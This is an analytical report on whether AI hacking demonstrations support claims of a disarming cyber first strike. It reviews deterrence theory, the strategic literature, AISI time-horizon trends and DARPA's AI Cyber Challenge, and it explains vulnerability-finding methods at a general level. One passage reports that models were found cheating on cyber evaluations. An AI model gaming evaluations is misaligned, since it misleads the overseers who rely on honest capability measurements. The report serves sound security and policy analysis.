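# What AI Hacking Demonstrations Show About a Disarming Cyber First Strike

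## What would a disarming cyber first strike require?

A disarming first strike is an attack that removes an opponent's ability to retaliate before the opponent can use it. The idea comes from nuclear strategy, where it originally meant destroying bombers and missiles before they could leave the ground. In the cyber version, the attacker breaks into the computers and networks the opponent's forces depend on and disables or corrupts them, so that the opponent can't send an order to retaliate or its weapons don't respond to one. The idea has drawn new interest because AI systems now find flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them. Some writers argue that a state with a large enough lead in AI could find and attack flaws in a rival's military systems, perhaps even those of its nuclear forces. How far the public demonstrations of AI hacking support that argument depends on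 what such a strike would have to achieve beyond breaking into a computer, which is a good deal.

### Why surviving forces deter an attack

The main obstacle to such a strike is second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces and command links that would survive an attack and could still retaliate. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) that deterrence depends on this capability rather than on the relative size of two arsenals. In an attack he imagined on ten bombers in ten strong shelters, each bomber on the ground had about one chance in a million of surviving. According to Wohlstetter, a retaliatory force must meet six requirements: operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, get a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, penetrate the defences there and destroy its targets. An attacker who makes the whole force fail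 any one of these has disarmed the opponent. The decision to retaliate is the most obvious target for hacking, since warnings and orders travel through computers and communications links.

Nuclear states have responded by spreading out their forces. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described how in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The United States keeps missiles in silos and on submarines, and also has bombers. Russia and China also move missiles around on large trucks, and Britain relies on submarines alone. One submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so an attacker who misses even one submarine may gain nothing. Lalwani sees three ways to undermine these arrangements: destroy every weapon, build missile defences that can stop whatever the opponent launches, or disable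 nuclear command and control, meaning the sensors, networks, procedures and people that warn of attack and carry launch orders. Arguments about AI hacking mostly concern command and control.

Specialists disagree about how complete a strike must be to be useful. Winter-Levy says the dominant view among academics is that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the United States. The US government has long based its policy on the rival view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On that view, even a partly successful cyberattack has military value, though it would leave the opponent armed.

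### Vulnerabilities, exploits and zero-days

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. Suppose a program sets aside 64 bytes of memory for a user's name but never checks the name's length. If someone sends 200 bytes, the extra bytes overwrite neighbouring memory, which is called a buffer overflow. Often the program just crashes. But the neighbouring memory may hold the address of the next instruction the program should run, and an attacker who works out which bytes overwrite that address can make the computer run instructions of their choice.

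An exploit is working code or input that uses a vulnerability to do something the system should forbid. Turning a crash into an exploit can take a lot of work. Modern operating systems randomize the layout of memory and block code from running in areas meant for data, so an input that succeeds on one machine may only crash another.

A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker, so no patch exists. The National Research Council's *At the Nexus of Cybersecurity and Public Policy* (2014) describes the most far-reaching kind as a flaw in a service that runs by default on every version of a popular program and that outsiders can reach over a network. An attacker could use such a flaw in many places at nearly the same time.

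Even a perfect exploit is useless if the attacker cannot deliver it. The National Research Council compares hacking to burgling a file cabinet. The burglar has to reach the cabinet (access), find that the lock is easy to pick (vulnerability), and then copy the papers, swap some pages or pour ink over them (payload). The same cabinet is much harder to reach on the International Space Station than in a Washington office, however good the burglar is with locks. The flight electronics of a fighter plane and most other sensitive military systems are closer to the cabinet on the space station than to the one in the office, which is more like a public website. A sensitive military system is a hardened target if it has few exposed services, strong controls, isolation and active defenders.

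### The steps from a flaw to a disarmed opponent

The political scientist Austin Long (2017), in *A cyber SIOP?*, asked what a cyber counterpart to the SIOP, the Cold War plan for American nuclear strikes, would involve. Planners would have to identify a target and its vulnerabilities, write malware that uses them, and establish a route in. A strike meant to disarm needs more than that, and it comes to about seven steps:

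1. Find a flaw. It has to be in software that the opponent's forces actually run, so the attacker must learn what they run and usually obtain a copy. For an intercontinental missile, Long expects that no complete specimen would be available, though parts or similar systems might be.
2. Build a reliable exploit. It has to work the first time, on machines the attacker may never have touched. Trying it on the real network could look like the start of a war, as Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours, so the attacker must rehearse on a model that is only as good as its intelligence about the original.
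3. Reach the target system. The attacker needs a foothold, a first working position inside the target network, and then a path to the machines that matter. Where no outside connection exists, this may take tampered hardware, a recruited insider or a radio transmission from an aircraft.
4. Stay hidden. The attacker has to keep its access from the day of entry until the day of the strike, through every software update and security check in between. Discovery could close the route and might itself provoke a crisis.
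5. Cause the intended military effect. Controlling a computer does not by itself stop a launch. The payload has to block a warning, an order or a weapon, and the attacker has to predict how trained crews will work around the fault.
6. Do so on all necessary targets at once. Any system that fails early warns the operators of the others, and any that keeps working may be enough for retaliation.
7. Keep them disabled long enough. The effect has to outlast the opponent's repairs and backups, until the opponent gives up or something else destroys its weapons.

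An attacker with a copy of the software can find flaws and build exploits on its own machines, so these steps are the easiest to demonstrate in public. The later steps, starting with reaching the target, depend on the opponent's equipment and people. Finding flaws faster may not help much if the attacker lacks the code itself or a way across a gap in the network. AI might help with those problems too, for instance by sifting intelligence or adapting malware to an unfamiliar system, but that claim needs separate evidence.

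Timing makes the later steps harder still. In a disarming strike, the attacker must succeed everywhere within minutes or hours, while the defender needs only one adequate force to survive. This nearly reverses the advantage that hackers are often said to have, which is that they need to succeed only once while the defender must succeed every time. According to the National Research Council, that advantage holds mainly when the intruder can choose the moment. An intruder on a timetable has a limited number of tries.

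Long also argues that attackers must gain access to most military targets before a crisis begins, or they often won't have the option of a cyber attack. Exploits carry over poorly from one target to another. The same nuclear warhead can hit an airfield or a bunker, but an exploit for an air-defence system's communications may be no use against a ballistic missile. A defender can take advantage of this by running different software on parallel systems, which multiplies the attacker's work. Flaws shared across systems reduce that work, so the attacker's task would become considerably easier if AI found many of them in military systems.

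According to Lindsay's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (2019), an operation against nuclear command and control would require long reconnaissance, rehearsal, knowledge of how the enemy's organisation behaves, and a channel for monitoring the intrusion and updating the code. (An isolated network, the kind most worth attacking, may offer no such channel.) Lindsay compares this to Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Stuxnet took years to prepare, and the plant it targeted had no missiles to launch.

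### Espionage, disruption and disarmament

Accounts of cyber conflict often run together three aims that demand very different things of the attacker.

Espionage means copying information without the owner noticing. The National Research Council found that nearly all known cyber incidents up to 2014 were espionage. A spy can take whatever is accessible, leave the rest and return later. Espionage and sabotage use the same methods of entry. According to a 2009 report from the National Academies, both need a vulnerability, access to it and a payload, and they differ mainly in their objective. A successful theft from a military network is therefore evidence that someone could reach it and stay hidden there, but much weaker evidence that the same intruder could have shut the network down on command and kept it down.

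Lindsay points out that a defender who finds malware in nuclear command and control cannot easily tell whether it is there to spy or to attack, and may assume the worst. An attacker preparing a disarming strike would risk being discovered and provoking that reaction for as long as it kept its access.

Disruption means stopping a system for minutes or hours, and there are now several military cases. According to The Record's *US used cyber weapons to disrupt Iranian air defenses during 2025 strikes* (2026), American operators hit a military system connected to Iran's nuclear sites, which helped keep Iran from firing surface-to-air missiles at US warplanes. During the raid that captured Venezuela's president in January 2026, hackers reportedly cut the power in Caracas and restored it within minutes, although SecurityWeek relays a report that some neighbourhoods near the raided base stayed dark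 for up to 36 hours. The role of hacking in that case is unclear, and CyberScoop concluded from the public evidence that "precision cyberattack" is too simple a label for an operation that used several military means.

The largest claim concerns the American attack on Iran that began at the end of February 2026. Nextgov's *How Cyber Command contributed to Operation Epic Fury against Iran* (2026) reported that General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, put Cyber Command among the "first movers" and said that space and cyber operations had left Iran unable to see, coordinate or respond effectively. If accurate, that is a serious military effect, but it came alongside air strikes, Iran had no nuclear weapons, and the operation could succeed without eliminating every means Iran had to respond. The security publication Lawfare also concluded that cyber operations have only a small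 window to make a large difference once a war starts.

Disarmament, the third aim, is stricter, because everything that could retaliate has to stay out of action. The phrase "first strike" can mislead. Jim Mitre of RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, told a Senate committee in 2025 that very advanced AI might allow a "splendid first cyber strike", meaning one that completely disables the victim's ability to strike back *by cyberattack*. A nuclear state that lost this ability would still have its missiles.

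### A cyberattack alone, or ahead of missiles

A cyberattack could in principle disarm an opponent by itself, leaving every missile intact but unusable, though this is the most demanding version of a disarming cyber first strike. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, note that the weapons are not networked and can't be hacked directly, which leaves the systems that transmit launch orders as a more plausible target. Blocking those orders may not be enough, because some states have planned for losing contact with their leaders. British submarines carry a letter in which the prime minister may order the commander to retaliate if the country appears to have been destroyed. Operators can also often repair the damage once they discover a cyberattack, so the attacker would have to keep the systems disabled while an opponent that still had all its warheads worked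 to restore them.

Most specialists therefore treat hacking as a supplement to other weapons. In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) write that cyber operations typically complement power in other domains. Long thinks it unlikely, though not impossible, that leaders would attack nuclear forces by cyber means alone. But he also thinks a disruption of only a few hours could vastly improve the results of other strikes, for example by revealing the locations of mobile launchers while keeping them from moving or firing.

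The attacker needs much less time in this supporting role. A land-based missile takes under 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. A submarine-launched missile on a low trajectory takes about 10 minutes to travel 2,000 kilometres, according to *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026). Several nuclear states plan to launch on warning, which means firing before the incoming warheads land. Pimpale doubts that an attacker could hack their warning systems outright, but thinks that flaws found by AI could confuse or delay the systems, or make operators less confident in what they see. Half an hour of doubt might be enough for the attacker's warheads to hit missiles still in their silos.

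Delaying a launch order would do very little about a submarine at sea. If the attacker does not know where the boat is, the crew can simply retaliate later. Suppressing launch on warning is one of six requirements that Pimpale sets for a successful nuclear first strike. The attacker must also destroy the silos, find and destroy the submarines, find and destroy the mobile launchers, intercept whatever survives, and be willing to break the taboo on using nuclear weapons. Hacking might help the attacker find some of these forces if it exposed the opponent's records of their locations. Missiles would still have to destroy them, and the hacking would have to work at the moment the missile attack required it.

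## Which AI demonstrations do first-strike arguments cite, and for what?

Most of the texts that debate an AI-enabled first strike cite no AI hacking demonstration. Their arguments rest on what a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, might be able to do. Pimpale is the main exception. He cites Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, as evidence that AI could help confuse a nuclear warning system. In their arguments about hacking, none of these texts mentions the AI Cyber Challenge (a US government contest for programs that find and patch flaws), Google's flaw-finding agent Big Sleep or any penetration-testing agent. Some of the texts predate the best demonstrations. The consultancy Booz Allen cites recent AI-run attacks but draws a different conclusion from them.

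### Arguments from a hypothetical superintelligence

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the most sweeping claim. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicts "superhuman hacking that can cripple much of an adversary's military force". He thinks the first superintelligences might be able to shut down ordinary militaries this way even before being widely deployed, so a lead of months could be decisive. But the methods he describes for disarming a nuclear state are mostly physical. Better sensors would find the submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of mouse-sized drones would sabotage the weapons, and mass-produced interceptors would stop whatever was left. He mentions remotely deactivating all the warheads only in brackets, as an example of what entirely new science might allow.

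Aschenbrenner supports this with two military comparisons, neither of which involves hacking. In the 1991 Gulf War, an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. When Iran fired about 300 missiles at Israel, the defenders intercepted 99% of them. Both cases show that a technological lead can matter a great deal. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and even the 1% of Iranian missiles that got through, about three, would have been a catastrophe if they had carried nuclear warheads. The claim about hacking rests on the assumption that billions of automated scientists and engineers would be good enough at it.

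In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) are more cautious about what hacking could achieve. They distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which lets a state subdue its rivals without disturbing nuclear deterrence, from a "strategic monopoly", which overturns deterrence. They put an AI cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure in the subnuclear category. They think nuclear forces might instead be threatened by sensors that make the ocean transparent, AI that locates mobile launchers, much better missile defence, and a "fog of war machine" that generates elaborate deceptions.

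As evidence that AI could attack infrastructure, Hendrycks and colleagues cite a warning from the US Department of Homeland Security, along with Stuxnet. The warning is a forecast, and Stuxnet shows what highly skilled people could do without modern AI. Their argument about what they call patch lag is better. Operators of power and water systems often leave flaws unpatched for years, because the system can't stop running or the software's developer has gone out of business, and an attacker needs only one flaw that the operators overlooked. This is a good reason to worry about power grids, but it does not apply well to a disarming strike, in which a single system that the attacker overlooked may be enough for retaliation. They do discuss one AI agent, ChaosGPT, which its creator instructed to cause harm, but they call such demonstrations "impotent" and mention them only when discussing loss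 of control of AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes cyberattacks to stop a rival from building superintelligence first. The targets are foreign AI data centres, as Delaney explains in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. Such sabotage can succeed by delaying a training project, which is far less demanding than keeping every nuclear weapon out of action.

Goldstein and Salib's essay for Lawfare also cites no demonstration. They imagine a country that could "throw 100 million Alan Turings at its adversaries' cyber defenses", and they name Aschenbrenner as one of the few people to have asked what such a country could do to nuclear arsenals. They are unsure of the answer themselves. They think the most common mistake in debates about AI is to underrate how much it could change, and the second most common is to assume an AI so powerful that no task is too hard for it. They also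 expect threatened states to react. The United States, for instance, could spread launch authority beyond the president so that one assassination or broken link would matter less.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives the fullest sceptical treatment of attacks on command networks, and it too is hypothetical. The attacker would have to destroy the central command posts and their satellite nodes, and sabotage any automatic retaliation system beforehand. Even if the attacker assassinated much of the line of succession and shut down the internet, a surviving commander could still send the order through hardened satellites or from an airborne command post. The attacker would realistically gain a few minutes or hours to hunt down the remaining weapons. The essay's answer to whether the United States could use a large AI lead to undermine China's deterrent is "Probably not", largely because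 China has its own AI industry and could keep repairing its deterrent while the United States remained unsure of success. The essay's hard numbers are about missile defence, such as the 1,600 or more space-based interceptors needed to reliably stop one North Korean missile.

The absence of demonstrations does not refute these arguments. Nobody can test a superintelligence that does not exist, and a test of a current model could at most show how far AI has come towards one. But the arguments are only as plausible as their assumptions, and they offer little to persuade a reader who doubts that superintelligence is coming or that it would be good at this task.

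### Pimpale's case for cheaper weapons

Pimpale's argument needs a much weaker assumption than superintelligence. He supposes that by the mid-2030s AI will do most of the design, integration and paperwork in military engineering, and that this will cut the cost of military hardware by about a factor of ten. OpenAI's *International Security* also traces the threat to deterrence to faster engineering, in a thought experiment where AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold and nuclear submarines become easier to find decades sooner than expected.

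The central quantity in Pimpale's argument is the cost-exchange ratio, meaning how much one side must spend to neutralise each additional weapon the other side builds. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, missile defence is a losing game. If the interceptor costs $100,000, the defence wins. (This example needs a hundredfold fall in cost. A tenfold fall would only bring the two sides level.)

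Pimpale's evidence comes from the aerospace industry. He cites a 2021 study that put aerospace manufacturing in the 70th percentile of industries for exposure to AI. He also breaks down the spending of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace: 28–48% goes on research and development, 21–22% on administration and sales, and 31–51% on making and launching the products. Star trackers, which measure a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000, although their parts may cost only a few thousand. These figures make large savings plausible, but they give less support to a tenfold saving. Even if AI made research, development, administration and sales free, total costs would still be 31–51% of their present level. The rest of the saving would have to come from factories, materials and components.

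He expects cheap engineering to make three of his six requirements for a first strike much easier to meet, through advances that don't involve hacking. Radar satellites could spot the surface wakes of moving submarines, laser satellites could detect boats down to about 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones could then follow them. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit could stop surviving missiles. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads and kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which might weaken the taboo on using them.

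Hacking is one way to slow down a launch on warning. In an earlier and longer essay, Pimpale breaks such a launch into six steps: sensors detect an attack, the data reaches the leaders, the leaders work out who is attacking and choose a response, the orders and codes go out, crews launch the missiles, and the missiles fly clear of their silos. All six must happen within about half an hour, so a serious delay at any step may be enough. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale writes that AI research has the most direct leverage in attacking the computers behind these steps, because the problem is almost entirely software and intelligence. But he also calls this the hardest method to guarantee, and warns that a defender who noticed someone probing the system could go on higher alert.

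Pimpale's reasons for thinking such an attack possible are mostly general. Command systems run a lot of old software, which almost certainly contains flaws, and Stuxnet reached computers with no internet connection. AI might also help with spying, for example by identifying disgruntled former employees of contractors. Pimpale says AI has already found flaws and developed exploits automatically, but he doesn't name any examples. In his shorter article from June 2026, he cites Mythos as evidence that AI-found flaws could confuse or delay a warning system, even if an attacker probably couldn't hack it outright.

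Mythos supports that claim in part, because it is good evidence that AI can find flaws in software it can examine. But Pimpale offers no demonstration that an attacker could obtain the software of a Russian or Chinese warning system, or get an exploit onto the system. His claim is more plausible for being modest, since confusing a system for a few minutes is easier than disabling it. He thinks that schemes to make leaders doubt a warning would probably gain only a few minutes and wouldn't prevent retaliation.

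Pimpale's argument does not depend on hacking, so the flaws that Mythos found are at most a small supporting part of it. Missiles from submarines close to the coast could land before leaders had assessed the attack and ordered a response, which he thinks would take at least 15 minutes. He describes the weakening of launch on warning as the part of a first strike that depends least on AI. In his view, missile defence is what makes a first strike viable, and he thinks the attacker might need around 100,000 interceptors in space, whereas the United States currently has 44, all on the ground.

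### Demonstrations cited for "cyber overmatch"

*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, a large contractor to the US military and intelligence agencies, relies much more heavily on demonstrations. It urges the United States to achieve "cyber overmatch", a lasting advantage in both attack and defence. It cites three incidents: the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face (a platform for sharing AI models), and reported attacks by suspected Chinese operators on government organisations in an Asian country. Booz Allen also had 18 American and Chinese models attack a realistic company network, and one completed every stage of an attack in the original round of tests.

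This evidence directly supports the company's claim that AI can now carry out intrusions with little human help. Booz Allen goes further and concludes that the spread of these abilities puts "even our most critical national security systems at risk". The evidence for that conclusion is much weaker, because the test network was the kind an ordinary business runs, and the attack ended with control of its user accounts and computers. The test did not require stopping a weapon from firing or keeping a command post offline. Booz Allen also sells cyber services to the government, so it has a commercial interest in raising alarm.

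Overmatch is a different goal from disarmament, because a country can have better hackers and better defences than its rival for decades and still be unable to prevent retaliation. Most of the company's recommendations are defensive or diagnostic: faster automated defences, binding deadlines for operators of critical infrastructure, and continuous measurement of what foreign models can do.

### The trend argument

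Probably the best argument connecting today's demonstrations to a first strike is that their limitations won't last, since it relies on measurements and doesn't assume that any current model could threaten a nuclear state. Pimpale makes a version of this argument about engineering. He cites a finding by METR, a research non-profit, that AI could complete one-hour software tasks with 80% reliability, and extrapolates to tasks of several days by the early 2030s. For hacking, the most useful measurements come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

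AISI estimates how long each hacking task would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 16 minutes. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months, so small changes in the doubling time soon make a large difference to the projected horizon.

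In late 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* put the doubling time at roughly eight months. According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months by February 2026. Over two years, the older figure implies an 8-fold increase and the newer one about a 34-fold increase. Two models released after that estimate, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, performed well above both trends. Mythos Preview completed all six of the tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours, on every attempt. AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

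Other researchers have found similar rates. The firm Lyptus Research estimated a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. An independent researcher had already estimated about five months in June 2025, as Peters (2025) recounts in *Extending Cyber Task Horizons*. Since one set of tasks gave five months in June and another gave eight in November, part of the shortening in AISI's estimates may come from the choice of tasks, models and starting date. The finding that capability doubles in well under a year looks much more robust.

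There are also good reasons to think the measured results understate what models can do. AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per task, to keep results comparable over time. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. One of its simulated attacks takes a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones did, and a state preparing an attack could pay for a very large number of them. Performance can also improve without a new release, as it did when a later version of Mythos Preview scored markedly better than the one AISI first tested.

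Demonstrated AI hacking ability has continued to rise. AISI's early tests used small, undefended networks on which the model already had a foothold, and critics could reasonably object that real targets are harder, but AISI has since built tougher networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, beat its hardest test network in every completed run, though the network had stronger controls and no deliberately planted route in. An earlier OpenAI model had failed every time. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the speed of this progress surprised AISI. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded the same week with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

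The longest task in AISI's set takes an expert 12 hours, and a working year of about 2,000 hours is a little over seven doublings longer. By a rough calculation, AI would be able to do a year of expert hacking work unaided about three years from now if the length of the tasks it can do doubles every 4.7 months, or about five years from now if it doubles every eight months. Operations such as Stuxnet took years to prepare partly because they needed so much skilled labour, which would stop being scarce on this trend.

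The calculation assumes the curve continues, but AISI warns that its curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law. Only six tasks in the set take eight hours or more, and few of those have been timed with real experts. Some of the measured success may also come from models cheating, which AISI has found in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

A bigger problem for the first-strike argument is that a time horizon measures only one of the things an attacker needs. AISI's tasks give the model a target it can reach and examine, but an attacker would first have to obtain the warning system's software and find a route onto its network. A doubling time for self-contained hacking tasks does not measure how fast AI is improving at either. AISI states that its May results do not show how these abilities would translate to defended real-world systems. Its later test against stronger controls only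 partly fills that gap.

The trend also affects how much a lead helps an attacker. In 2026 AISI found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed on hacking tasks about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a gap of four to seven months means that the leader can handle tasks roughly two to three times as long. A rival that far behind can use nearly the same tools to find and fix its own security flaws, so an attacker would probably need a much larger lead, or far better models that it had kept secret. Aschenbrenner may still be right that a lead of months could matter if progress became fast enough.

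## What did DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge show, and does it carry over to military software?

The AI Cyber Challenge is missing from the main first-strike arguments, but it is one of the best-documented tests of how well software can find flaws without human help. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the contest from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health research. DARPA wanted defensive tools that would find and fix flaws in the open-source code that hospitals, utilities and banks rely on. But finding flaws is also the first step towards a disarming strike, so the contest gives a good idea of how far AI had come with that step by August 2025. It did not test exploit-building or any later step.

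### How the contest worked

Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final. Each finalist had built a cyber reasoning system, a program that finds, proves and patches vulnerabilities. The rules prohibited human interaction, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second. Each system ran for about 143 hours, with up to $85,000 to spend on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

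Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the contest in *SoK*. Some of them were on the winning team and others worked for the organisers, so they had unusual access to the data but also some interest in the contest looking good. The targets were real open-source programs in C and Java, such as the data-transfer tool curl, the network analyser Wireshark and the PDF library PDFBox. The organisers planted flaws in this code, mostly new ones modelled on past vulnerabilities, so that a language model couldn't recall the answer from its training data. In some tasks a flaw anywhere in the program counted, while in others entrants also received a list of recent changes to the code and had to find flaws that those changes had introduced or exposed.

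A system earned up to 2 points for a proof of vulnerability, which is an input that makes the program crash or otherwise misbehave. It earned up to 6 for a patch that fixed the flaw and left the program working, up to 1 for judging whether another tool's warning was genuine, and up to 7 for matching proofs, patches and warnings that belonged to the same flaw. A wrong match could lose it up to 7 points. Late submissions earned as little as half the points. Inaccurate systems also lost part of their score on a task, about 6% if half of their submissions were wrong and 13% if only 40% were right.

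These weights reflect how much work each submission would save a developer, so the overall ranking does not measure how good the teams are at attacking. The team 42-b3yond-6ug came second on proofs of vulnerability but sixth overall, because a bug in its submission software lost it most of its patch points.

### How a cyber reasoning system works

The seven systems differed a lot, but most of them did roughly the following:

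1. Build the program with extra checks, called sanitizers, that stop it as soon as it does something like writing outside the memory it has set aside. Without these checks, an overflow might pass unnoticed.
2. Run a fuzzer, a tool that feeds the program enormous numbers of slightly altered inputs and watches for crashes. When an input reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps it and alters it further. The inputs go in through a test harness, a short program that hands each one directly to some part of the target.
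3. Get the fuzzer past obstacles. Random changes almost never produce a valid spreadsheet or a correctly compressed file, so the fuzzer gets stuck at the first check. A language model can read the code, work out the format and write a Python script that generates valid inputs.
4. Search the code for suspicious places. Static analysis tools examine code without running it, for example by tracing whether data from outside can reach a risky operation. Five teams combined language models with such tools to draw up lists of likely flaws, and most of these then had a model try to write an input to trigger each one, using a debugger to see how far the attempt got.
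5. Confirm each crash by repeating it, and group the crashes that seem to have the same cause.
6. Write a patch. A language model reads the crash report, searches the code for the cause and proposes a change. The system then rebuilds the program, checks that the old input no longer crashes it, and usually runs the program's own tests. If something fails, the model tries again.

Teams relied on language models to different degrees in this work. *Two-year Recap* (lkmidas, 2025), by a member of 42-b3yond-6ug, describes a system that relied on conventional fuzzers to find flaws and used models mainly to write input generators and patches. Theori, a security company whose system came third, had its models run as much of the process as possible.

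### The results

The systems analysed 54 million lines of code. DARPA first announced that they had found 54 of 70 planted flaws, but the organisers later established that there had been only 63. The corrected figures appear in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), and they compare with the 2024 semifinal as follows:

| | Semifinal (August 2024) | Final (August 2025) |
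|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 of 59 (37%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 of 59 (25%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |

The totals combine all the teams' findings. The Trail of Bits system, for example, found 28 flaws on its own. But an attacker could also run several systems side by side, so the totals aren't misleading for this purpose.

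Better AI explains only part of the impressive improvement over one year. According to lkmidas, the semifinal budgets were hundreds of times smaller than in the final, and the systems had about four hours per program. The semifinal also included the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, where only one team found anything. The organisers dropped it from the final.

In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the programme's manager, Carney, put total spending at about $359,000, including $82,000 on language models, and the cost per successful task at about $152. The $152 is the average cost of any scoring proof, patch, warning assessment or match, not the cost of finding a flaw. At that price, $359,000 would pay for about 2,400 successes, so the count must include many submissions about the same flaws. Trail of Bits spent $39,600 and found 28 flaws, or about $1,400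 per flaw, including the cost of its patches. These figures exclude engineers' time, and each finalist received $2 million to improve its system during the year before the final. Still, even $1,400 per flaw is trivial for a state preparing a war.

### What decided the scores

Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, nearly 80% more than Trail of Bits. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the differences between teams to whether their systems kept running. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early but then stalled, probably because a Wireshark task needed about a terabyte of disk space. The scheduler of another team, Lacrosse, ran out of memory and never recovered. Accuracy also mattered, since Theori would have come second without its penalty for wrong submissions.

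These breakdowns matter less for an attacker, who could restart a crashed system and has no reason to leave it alone for six days. The difficulty of the flaws matters more, and fuzzing, a technique that predates language models, could find over half of them. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer, with no language model, for up to six hours on each relevant harness and repeated this three times. It found 34 of the 63 planted flaws: 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs tend to have stricter formats.

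The contest systems found 22 flaws that the plain fuzzer missed, and Zhang and colleagues credit language models for most of that gain. The models could work out, for instance, that an input had to be a valid PDF containing a particular kind of form, or that the program would decode a web address before using it. But 15 of the 22 flaws were in tasks that came with a list of recent changes, so the systems knew roughly where to look.

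Every system failed on some of the same flaws. Triggering two of them, in curl, required an input that would survive several steps of encryption or scrambling, and the models' errors accumulated over those steps. In PDFBox, one easily triggered hang kept interrupting the fuzzer before it could reach deeper flaws. The difficulty with encryption could matter for military communications, but a better model seems likely to overcome it.

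The patches were less reliable than the headline figures suggest. Even Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits, two of the more accurate teams, got 16–21% of their patches wrong. A typical wrong patch stopped the crash without fixing the underlying error. A defender would therefore need people to check the patches, at least with 2025 models.

### Use since the contest

The teams released their code, but when Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined it in *OSS-CRS*, they found that all seven systems were largely unusable outside their original teams more than half a year later. Team Atlanta's system needed more than 20 cloud machines and could not take on a new project without the contest's cloud set-up, which no longer existed. After Chin and colleagues adapted the system to run elsewhere, it found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them high-severity, in eight projects.

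The teams themselves have had more success. Cybersecurity Dive reported in May 2026 that the finalists had found 83 flaws by that March in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite. DARPA paid them $830,000 in extra prizes for this work. *Hack to the Future* gives more recent figures for individual teams. Its author, Helen Woeste, works for OSTIF, a group that helped report the contest's findings to the affected projects. One team's system, FuzzingBrain, had found 62 flaws in 26 projects, and maintainers had confirmed 43 of them. Another team, 42-b3yond-6ug, had found 12 flaws in the Linux kernel and related components, which the final did not include.

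The flaws found later are better evidence of what AI can do than the planted ones, because they occurred naturally. But they were also in open-source software, or in products whose makers cooperated.

### What the entrants had and an attacker may lack

The contest gave its entrants a good deal of help that an attacker on a military system could not count on:

- The source code, written in a language that people and language models can read. An attacker may have only the compiled program, a long string of machine instructions, or not even that.
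- Everything needed to build and run the program, including sanitizers. Military software may run only on special hardware, and a copy that the attacker can't run is hard to fuzz.
- A test harness that fed inputs to the right part of the program. The attacker would have to write one, which means first working out how data enters the system.
- Planted flaws in most of the tasks. An attacker doesn't know whether a usable flaw exists.
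- Sometimes a list of recent changes, or a warning that pointed to a suspicious line.

The lack of source code is probably the biggest obstacle to applying the results to military software. Manufacturers usually supply firmware, the software inside a device, only in compiled form, so Trail of Bits had to build an entirely new system to analyse it for its work on medical equipment. DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge (2014–2016) had automated systems attack compiled programs, but these were custom programs on an operating system called DECREE, not software from equipment in real use.

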